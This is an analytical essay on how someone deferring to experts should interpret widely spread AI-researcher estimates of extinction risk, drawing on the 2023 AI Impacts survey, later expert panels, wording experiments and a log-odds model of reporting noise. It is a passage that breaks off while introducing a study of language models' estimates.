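# What wide disagreement among AI researchers about extinction should do to the belief of someone who defers to them

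## The question a deferring reader faces

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause human extinction. They mostly worry that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Researchers still give probabilities in surveys and interviews, and the industry's shorthand for such a figure is p(doom). An *extinction estimate* is a respondent's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or, where a survey words the question that way, a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

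These estimates cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no figure but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. CBS News reported another estimate from inside Anthropic in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Experts also disagree when asked for a yes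 or no. Three of the five who answered the title question of The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no.

Suppose that someone with no training in AI wants to believe what the experts believe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was in a similar position in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be, rather than as an expert or out of alarm. Climate change had always troubled him more, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. His remedy is to read the arguments and judge them for himself, which takes time and some aptitude.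 A person who would rather defer to the experts has a different problem, because the experts disagree with one another.

### Modesty and its critics

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A forager who thinks an unfamiliar mushroom is as likely to be poisonous as not has a credence of 0.5 that it is poisonous. A *modest reasoner* sets their own view aside on questions that experts have studied and takes their credence from the experts. The forager becomes one by ignoring their hunch and relying on mycologists instead. A modest reasoner's *deferent credence* is the credence they hold after hearing the experts. If every mycologist puts the chance of poison at 2%, the forager's deferent credence is 0.02. *Higher-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports, as distinct from uncertainty about the event itself.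 A mycologist who says 2% but suspects that a better reading of the same cap and gills would support 20% has higher-order uncertainty. A colleague who is sure that 2% is the right figure has none, although neither knows whether the mushroom is poisonous.

Gregory Lewis (2017) argues for a strong form of modesty in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally well informed and equally good judges, but Adam's credence that a tree is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing else about the tree, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 0.6. Over thousands of such trees, averaging their credences would produce less error than consistently siding with one of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same as Oliver, since neither has better grounds than he does for thinking the other is mistaken.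 The argument is stronger when the other party knows far more. Lewis compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who has already read the clock learns practically nothing from the sundial. So a modest reasoner should give almost no weight to their own impression of how dangerous AI is.

The main objection is that experts differ in how much trust they deserve, and that a person has to use their own judgment to find out how much. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) fully trusts the market prices of heavily traded shares, because anyone who spots an error can get rich by correcting it. He did not defer to the Bank of Japan in the same way, because its governors earned no bonus when the economy did well and no outsider could profit by correcting their policy. He therefore saw nothing odd in believing a few economics bloggers who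 thought the bank was creating too little money. (The bank later changed course and growth picked up, though Yudkowsky admits that he picked a favourable example.) In the discussion below his essay, Lewis says this position depends on two claims, that expert bodies fail in this way fairly often and that a critic can reliably tell when. He doubts the critics' record on the second. However, most of the philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a consistent modest reasoner would seem obliged to give up modesty. Lewis answers by exempting the principle from itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

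Extinction estimates are an awkward case for defenders of modesty because they have none of the features that lead Yudkowsky to trust share prices. Nobody collects a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, and forecasters have no series of successes and failures to learn from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and denies that the experts' guesses are better than anyone else's. Even Hinton told CNN, according to Axios, that people who give these probabilities are reporting a gut feeling. But a layperson's own opinion has no more data behind it, so these objections are not a reason to fall back on it. As Lewis points out, an objection to the experts that applies equally to the critic does not put the critic ahead. Picking the right expert is also not much easier than answering the question directly. The philosopher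 Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Knowing Our Limits* that amateurs can readily find evidence that they are unreliable judges of which side in an expert dispute is more reliable, and that this evidence should usually make them less confident.

Even if modesty is right, at least for a person who cannot do better alone, we still need to know what it requires. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the experts where they converge and, where they do not, to "have little confidence in any answer." This is clear enough for a question such as whether a tree is an oak, since someone with little confidence in either yes or no has a credence somewhere in the middle. But the experts on extinction give probabilities as their answers. Someone can follow the rule by having little confidence that 5% is the right figure, and equally little that 80% is, and still not know what credence to have in extinction.

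### Ten answers, and ten identical ones

In an invented example, ten experts give extinction estimates of 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. This *ten-answer panel* has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites similar figures, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from a 2023 survey question with 1,321 responses. The *spread* of a panel is how far its members' estimates lie from one another. One common measure of spread, the standard deviation, is about 24 percentage points here, which is larger than the mean.

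The mean is an odd summary of these ten experts' answers. None of them said 16.3% or anything very near it, and seven gave a lower figure. The answer of 80% contributes 8 of the 16.3 points, and without it the mean falls to 9.2%. The median, however, would still be 5% if the four highest answers (10%, 20%, 40% and 80%) had all been 6%. A modest reasoner who adopts the median therefore ignores how worried the worried experts are. Adopting 50%, as one might on a yes-or-no question where the experts split, would be worse than either, because it would leave the modest reasoner more alarmed than nine of the ten.

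For comparison, take a second panel of ten experts, all of whom answer 16.3%.

| | Ten-answer panel | Unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Median | 5% | 16.3% |
| Standard deviation | about 24 points | 0 |
| Experts who answer 10% or more | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean of the five lowest answers | 1.6% | 16.3% |
| Mean of the five highest answers | 31% | 16.3% |

Someone who looks only at the mean will treat the panels alike. Whether the unanimous panel is the better guide depends on how its members came to agree. Lewis distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", formed from their own look at the evidence, from their credence all things considered, which also takes in what other people think. Agreement on 16.3% is impressive if ten experts studied the evidence separately, but if one did the work and the other nine deferred, the panel holds only one independent judgment.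 On a panel that disagrees, experts who moved toward their colleagues before answering will show less spread than their separate judgments would have, and an outsider who averages their answers will count some of those judgments more than once.

### What the spread might change

The difference between the panels could matter to a modest reasoner in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Most obviously, it could change the probability they adopt. Every sensible method of combining the unanimous panel's answers gives 16.3%. For the ten-answer panel, the mean and the median differ by a factor of more than three, and other averages give other results. The spread alone is no reason to adopt a higher or a lower figure, but it makes the result depend on the method. A modest reasoner who hoped to leave all the judging to the experts therefore still has to choose a method.

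Disagreement could also leave the number alone and change how firmly to hold it. Suppose the modest reasoner adopts 16.3% with both panels, then learns that the five experts with the lowest estimates are much the better judges. With the ten-answer panel, the deferent credence should drop to about 1.6%. If the five highest were the better judges instead, it should rise to about 31%. With the unanimous panel, neither discovery would change the credence. Philosophers call a credence more *resilient* the less it would move on new evidence, and in this respect the unanimous panel supports a more resilient credence. This makes no difference to someone who must accept or refuse a single bet on extinction now, without learning more, since they have the same reason to accept it at 16.3% in either case. But someone who could first pay to find out which experts are the better judges has a reason to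 do so only if the experts disagree.

A more radical possibility is that someone who has heard ten answers between 0 and 80% should represent their belief with a set of probabilities rather than a single credence such as 0.163 or 0.05. People drawn to this view think a single figure is more precise than the experts' answers justify. The alternative is to keep the single figure and state separately how easily it would change. The choice matters for action, because someone whose probabilities run from 0 to 80% may find that a burdensome precaution is worthwhile on some of them but not on others.

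How far the spread should do any of these things depends on why the experts disagree, and the ten numbers allow at least three explanations. The first is *shared ignorance*, in which the evidence about future AI is too thin to support any particular figure, and each expert has settled on one of the many that a reasonable person could defend. All ten experts then share the higher-order uncertainty, including those who answered 0 and 80%. Shendruk holds an extreme version of this view, arguing that if the numbers have no basis, their wide spread is unsurprising and averaging them only produces another baseless number.

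The experts may instead form *two camps*, groups whose estimates and supporting beliefs go together and differ sharply from the other group's. The seven members of the panel who answered 10% or less have a mean of about 3%, and the three who answered 20% or more have a mean of about 47%. If the camps divide there, a deferent credence of 16.3% amounts to a 70% chance that the first group is right and a 30% chance that the second is, and does not imply that the danger is probably middling. Lewis observes that economists also divide into schools, that such clustering makes the positions in between less plausible, and that an outsider who finds the schools equally able cannot say which is correct.

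The experts may also disagree less than it appears, with much of the spread coming from *noisy answers*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts attach no time frame to their estimates, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader catastrophe. Even one person's published figures can vary. Yampolskiy's is 99.9% in that work and 99.99% in Axios, a tenfold difference in the chance that things go well. Averaging works best if the spread is noise. Lewis likens it to taking repeated readings from a poor thermometer. The expected error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, which is about 8 points for the ten-answer panel. But this holds only if the experts err independently and their errors centre on the right answer. For the unanimous panel the same formula gives an error of zero, even though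 ten people can agree and be wrong. A *common error*, a mistake that all the experts share, does not show up in the spread. To tell ignorance, camps and noise apart, a reader has to know more than the ten numbers: what else the experts believe, how their answers change with the wording of the question, and whether they change their answers when they hear the other side.

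## What surveys show about the spread

The ten-answer panel resembles the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with eight colleagues in October 2023. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in 2025.

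### The 2023 survey

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and emailed the 20,066 whose addresses they could find. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people who could have replied, 2,778 did, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received $50 or an equivalent reward for about 15 minutes' work.

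Only about one in ten survey respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A modest reasoner who relies on the survey is deferring to people who know how AI systems work but mostly do not specialise in what those systems might do to humanity.

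To keep the survey short, the team showed each person only some of the questions, chosen at random. The extinction question had three wordings. About half the respondents were asked how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. About a quarter saw a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and another quarter saw a version that added "within the next 100 years". Everybody also got a question about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist, respondents had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

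In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace says that only 655 people answered the 100-year version because the rest never saw it, not because they skipped it, as some critics concluded. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the three extinction questions. Because the questions were assigned at random, the three groups should differ only by chance.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
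|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column explains a figure that people often quote from this survey, that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It looks like a margin of error but is simply the lowest and highest results from four different questions. Someone who wants to know how many respondents put the overall chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more should use 47%. (The loss-of-control question drew higher answers than the general one even though it describes a narrower event, which is a sign that wording matters.)

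### Which answers pull the mean above the median

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statistics on the general question in the preprint of the same paper. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and the middle half of the answers, from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, spanned 19 points. The lower quartile must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%. The survey's quartiles are probably about the same as the ten-answer panel's, which are 1% and 20%, since people tend to give round numbers.

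The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The less worried half answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The more worried half must contribute at least 13.7 points, so they averaged at least 27%. If the quartiles are indeed 1% and 20%, the top quarter averaged at least 39%, which accounts for about 60% of the mean. Some of them must have answered more than 50%, because otherwise the standard deviation could not be as high as 23 points.

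Grace would not be surprised if many of the people who entered 0% or 1% had a tiny fraction of a percent in mind. More exact answers from them would leave the median where it is and barely change the mean. They would make a large difference only to methods that average odds, for which 1% and 0.001% are far apart.

The question about long-run outcomes had the same median, 5%, but a lower mean, 9%, and fewer high answers. One respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25% or more, whereas about a quarter gave roughly 20% or more on the general extinction question. Someone who defers by adopting the median would get the same credence from both questions, but someone who adopts the mean would get a credence almost twice as high from the general question.

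### A larger sample does not mean more agreement

The same team asked 149 researchers the general question in 2022. Their answers had a mean of 15.7%, a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 22 points. The 2023 survey had nearly nine times as many respondents and covered four more venues, yet its results were almost identical, so the wide spread in 2023 was not an accident of who replied.

The *standard error*, the expected error of the average, fell from 1.8 points in 2022 to 0.6 points in 2023 because more researchers responded, but they disagreed as much as before. The result of 16.2%, with an error bar of about one point on either side, is a precise finding about the average opinion of researchers like those who replied, though readers could easily mistake it for a precise finding about AI. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the band around their average forecast of when high-level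 machine intelligence will arrive narrowed only because more people answered.

Answers vary little with seniority, so deferring only to the best qualified respondents does little to reduce the disagreement. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was 59% among those whose work had at least 1,000 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. It was somewhat lower, 48%, among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. On the extinction questions, researchers in universities and in industry both had a median of 5%. Those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe.

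The median answer was also higher among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject (9%) than among those who had thought about it little (5%). Careful thought may lead to more concern, or concerned people may think about the subject more. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which is true. The medians of these groups differ by at most five points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 23, so most of the disagreement must be among people of the same region, employer and seniority.

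Many respondents were also individually unsure. When they divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad one. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Optimists and pessimists therefore often disagreed less than those labels suggest.

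The answers don't measure higher-order uncertainty, which is how unsure each researcher is about their own estimate. A researcher who settled on 5% after working through the arguments gives the same answer as one who typed 5% because the form required a number. To tell them apart, the team would have had to ask how far each person's estimate might move, or what range of estimates they thought reasonable.

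### The people who did not reply

The survey's response rate was 15%, and the other 85% may think differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If researchers who find the subject far-fetched tend to decline, the survey will be missing many of the lowest estimates.

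Grace replies that few people can have refused for this reason. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who did start, 95% finished. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Only twelve answered, and two of them said that one reason was their dislike of the likely effects of such research, for example that it might draw attention away from present risks to long-term ones.

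The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women, researchers in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to reply. People in Asia were also slightly less likely to reply, and since researchers educated there gave higher extinction estimates, a balanced sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

This is a good defence, but several hundred sceptics who didn't answer could still change the median, the survey's most quoted result. The people most likely to share Dietterich's reason are the 492 who opened the survey and left. Suppose all of them would have given less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Adding them to the 2,704 who answered that question would lower the share who gave 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That is a harsh assumption, since many of the 492 probably left before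 they reached any mention of extinction, and some would have left because they were busy.

The spread is much harder to explain away. Suppose that for each of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question, another researcher did not answer but would have said 0. The mean would then be 8.1% instead of 16.2%, and the median would fall to 0 or very near it, but the standard deviation would still be 18 points. Missing sceptics could make the survey badly wrong about what a typical researcher believes, but there would still be no consensus unless they made up nearly all of the majority who did not answer.

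Bias could also run the other way, if people who work on AI safety were especially keen to take part. Grace thinks they probably were, but that there are too few of them to matter much. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction. However, even if the median is sound, a small surplus of very worried respondents could raise the survey's mean of 16.2%, much as the single answer of 80% does in the ten-answer panel.

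### Newer surveys, with other people and other questions

All these answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". It is unclear how the estimates have changed since then. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, yet their answers to the general extinction question stayed almost the same.

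In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to establish a trend. A researcher's support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because someone who puts the risk at 2% might find it intolerable, while someone who puts it at 20% might think a slowdown would not help.

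A University College London survey asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, presents the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk now, not as predictions. Read this way, the answers are compatible with the extinction estimates from the 2023 survey, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and is certain that AI will spread false information may well name false information as their main worry. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern in the next thirty years.

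Someone who defers to AI researchers can therefore learn from the London survey how many of them put extinction first, but almost nothing about how far apart their probabilities are. Its sample is also no safer from non-response bias, since AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The split shows that respondents disagreed, but not by how much. Two people who both put the chance at 3% could answer differently if only one of them considers a 3% chance plausible.

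The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from the same kinds of people in repeated waves. The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included a question about the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Participants gave separate answers for slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

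This event differs from the one in the 2023 survey because it includes disasters that most of humanity would survive and leaves out a permanent loss of power in which few people die. LEAP's medians also cannot show how much its experts disagree. But because the organisers separated the two scenarios, we can ask how much of the spread in other surveys might come from different expectations about the speed of progress.

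Disagreement about how fast AI will progress seems to explain only a small part of the spread. Two experts could both accept LEAP's medians of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and still differ threefold in their overall probabilities. Ignoring any scenario in between, an expert who is 90% sure that progress will be slow arrives at 2.8%, and one who is 90% sure that it will be rapid arrives at 9.2%. But no belief about speed could take either of them below 2% or above 10%, so experts who answer 0 or 40% must disagree with them about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed. In their written explanations, LEAP's forecasters disagreed, for example, about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before one on this scale could happen.

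In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees, who were leading figures in AI safety, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Those who expected AI capable of doing most jobs to arrive sooner had a weak tendency to give higher estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected arrival dates account for about 6% of the variance in the estimates.

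These respondents work on the risk and know the arguments well, so someone who defers to experts might reasonably prefer them to AI researchers in general. But they agree with one another no more than those researchers do. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 said 70% or more. The standard deviation was 24 points, about the same as in the 2023 survey. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, a span of 36 points. The span in 2023 was 19 points, and half of all respondents then answered between 0 and 5%. Deferring to this group would raise the median from 5% to 25% but would not reduce the spread.

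The low end is also missing for a reason unrelated to evidence about AI. People who think extinction very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, so few of them would be at such a meeting. The survey therefore gives a fair idea of how much people who already take the risk seriously still disagree, but it cannot show that greater expertise leads to higher estimates.

Part of the disagreement at the summit was about what the question meant. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of today's kind were left. Someone who shared the second attendee's expectations but read "disempowerment" more literally would have given a much higher number.

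## Experiments on how wording moves the answers

Anyone who gives an extinction estimate has to turn a vague belief into a number. Two people with the same belief may pick different numbers, so some of the spread in estimates must come from this step. Researchers can test how much by changing the wording of a question and seeing how far the answers move.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The most startling result of this kind comes from a survey of 912 members of the public, not AI researchers. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey in 2022 alongside their forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that he wanted ordinary people as a comparison group and found them through Prolific, an online platform. Williams, who wrote about the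 tournament with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and US.

When these people answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Karger's team then went back to them with ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time the respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

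Since the same people gave both sets of answers, a difference between groups cannot explain the change. But the team changed both the answer format and the examples shown, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Some respondents may also have taken a list of very rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. In later work the team removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only mean that the risk is very low, 1 in 30 million reflects their beliefs no better than 2% did.

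Karger tells a similar story about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he remembers it, she said on a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. Someone who recorded only the number would classify her as worried.

At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not yet tried this on AI experts or superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). The team was also testing different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, so that it could check the answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. The drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million shows that at least one of the two medians is badly wrong as a measure of belief, but no such check exists for extinction, so we can't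 tell which one.

### Whether 5% means 5%

If AI researchers react to percentages in the same way, their median answer of 5% could stand for a far smaller probability. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts FAQ. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. If 5% really means less than 1%, then either answers of 10% and 50% are also confused attempts at tiny numbers, or many researchers believe more than 10% while few believe anything near 5%, and both would be strange. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and points out that the lower answers may not be more reliable. She would also expect people who have thought a lot about the subject to give lower estimates, because they would have come across other examples of rare events, but their estimates are similar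 or somewhat higher.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because many of Karger's respondents seem to have done what Grace finds hard to imagine, starting with a figure of a few percent and ending with one in several million. The argument from further thought is not decisive either, since the concern may have come before the thought. Her point about the high answers is much stronger, because a researcher who writes 50% or 80% can hardly mean one in a million. The preprint by Grace and colleagues is more cautious than the FAQ. In it, they accept that their respondents may show a similar effect to some extent, though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it.

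If Karger's effect does apply to researchers, their answers understate how far apart they are in terms of odds. Suppose that the six experts in the ten-answer panel who answered 5% or less all really believe one in a million. The median then falls from 5% to practically zero, but the mean falls only from 16.3% to 15%, and the standard deviation is still about 25 points. The gap in odds grows much more, because someone who says 10% gives odds about twice as high as someone who says 5%, but over 100,000 times as high as someone who believes one in a million.

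### How far wording moves AI researchers

Grace's team tested the effect of wording on AI researchers, most clearly in questions about dates. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others estimated its probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team also asked some people when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task. This moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. The team cannot fully explain the gap. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, including that only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

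Wording therefore affected AI researchers' answers too, but by a factor of two to four, far less than six orders of magnitude. The three versions of the extinction question made even less difference, since the median was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other two.

Grace argues from these medians that researchers as a group put the overall risk at 5% or more, because the overall risk includes catastrophes within a century and those caused by loss of control. This is a sound inference about the group's stated answers, and the survey's most quoted result clearly doesn't depend on a single wording.

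Individual researchers' estimates may still be unstable. Nobody saw more than one version, so a person who wrote 5% might have written 20% in reply to another. The median is also an insensitive test when people favour round numbers, since 5 and 10 are neighbouring choices. The versions describe different events, but researchers answered all three in the same format, with no examples of rare events for comparison, so if percentages lead them to overstate small risks, this could happen equally in all three.

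Limiting the question to the next 100 years hardly reduced the spread of answers. The standard deviation was 22.2 points with the limit and 23 without it, and it rose to 26 when the question specified loss of control as the cause. If researchers disagreed because some had the next few decades in mind and others the whole future, the limit should have brought their answers closer together. Vagueness about time therefore explains very little of the disagreement in this survey, though it may well matter for the p(doom) estimates that public figures give in interviews.

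### Different events under one name

People who agree about the future can also give different answers because they have different events in mind. Two experts might both think there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. If one answers for literal extinction and the other includes loss of control, they will say 1% and 10%.

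Grace counts this ambiguity among the survey's weaknesses. Her team included disempowerment to cover any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, so nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for extinction itself. She suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. A headline that calls the survey's results the "risk of extinction" may therefore mislead.

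The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is vaguer still. The median answer to the question that used it was also 5%, so Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability people gave it was for extinction or similar disempowerment. The means do not fit this very well. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, and they averaged 9% for an extremely bad outcome but about 16.6% for extinction or disempowerment across the three versions of that question. If every such catastrophe is extremely bad, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Perhaps some respondents do not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Or the format may have changed the answer, because dividing 100% among five outcomes led people to leave less for the worst one.

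Loose definitions can also hide disagreement. Two experts may both say 10%, when one means the chance that everyone dies and the other means the chance that AI rules over a comfortable humanity. Averaging their answers solves neither problem, because it blends probabilities of different events. Someone who wants to defer to experts about literal extinction needs their answers to a question about extinction alone.

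### Separating belief from reporting error

Even with a perfectly clear question, people would make mistakes in turning beliefs into numbers. A simple model of these mistakes uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. This scale suits small probabilities because it treats the step from 1% to 0.1% as a large one. In the model, each expert's answer is their belief plus a reporting error that is unrelated to the belief and zero on average. It follows that

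variance of the answers = variance of the beliefs + variance of the reporting errors.

Suppose every expert believes the probability of extinction is 2%, which is about −3.9 in log-odds. Half of them report a figure 2 log-odds units too high, or about 13%, and half report one 2 units too low, or about 0.3%. To an outsider, the experts seem to differ by a factor of more than forty, although they agree completely. The mean of their answers is 6.7%, over three times what any of them believes. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability gives 2%.

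The mean is too high because errors of equal size in log-odds have unequal effects in percentage points. Starting from 2%, an error of 2 units upward adds about 11 points, while the same error downward removes less than 2. If the right figure were 50%, the same errors would give answers of 88% and 12%, and their mean would be correct. The log-odds average recovers the right figure here only because the errors were symmetric on that scale. If people were equally likely to be 1 percentage point too high or too low, the ordinary mean would be the right one to use.

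Noise alone could explain the spread among eight of the panel's ten answers. The other two are 0, which has no finite log-odds, so they have to be left out. The eight have a variance of about 3.3 in log-odds, and errors of plus or minus 2 units would have a variance of 4. So we can't tell from the spread alone whether these eight experts disagree at all.

Separating belief from error would require asking the same experts again after they had forgotten their first answers. If their beliefs had not changed and their errors the two times were unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds would equal the share of the variance that comes from belief. This share cannot be calculated from the 2023 survey, because each person answered one version of the extinction question once. Repeating the question would also miss some errors. An expert who always writes 5% to mean "very unlikely"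 would do so both times, and the error would look like belief. It would be better to change the format the second time, as Karger did.

A modest reasoner who knew what share of the variance among the eight experts' answers was noise could correct for it. If the share is half, and beliefs and errors both follow a bell curve in log-odds, the best guess at each expert's belief is halfway in log-odds between their answer and the group's average. That log-odds average corresponds to 10.7%, so an answer of 80% becomes about 41% and an answer of 1% becomes about 3%. The ordinary mean of the eight answers falls from 20.4% to about 14%. The correction grows with the share of noise, from no change when there is no noise to every answer becoming 10.7% when the spread is all noise.

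To the extent that the spread in researchers' answers is noise, someone who defers to them should pull extreme answers toward the centre and prefer an average that suits the kinds of errors people make. They can also hold the resulting credence more firmly.

None of this protects against an error that all the experts share. When the median answer of Karger's respondents went from 2% to 1 in 30 million, it moved by more than 13 units of log-odds, compared with 2 units in the example. A shift in the median is mostly a shift in one direction, so it adds little to the spread and does not cancel in an average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a whole group can be wrong together than that disagreement between experts is noise, though people sometimes cite it for the latter.

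### Language models that agree

Repeated questioning is much easier with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model for a probability, a range 90% likely to contain the true figure, and the most likely cause. Kauk asked five times at each setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering.

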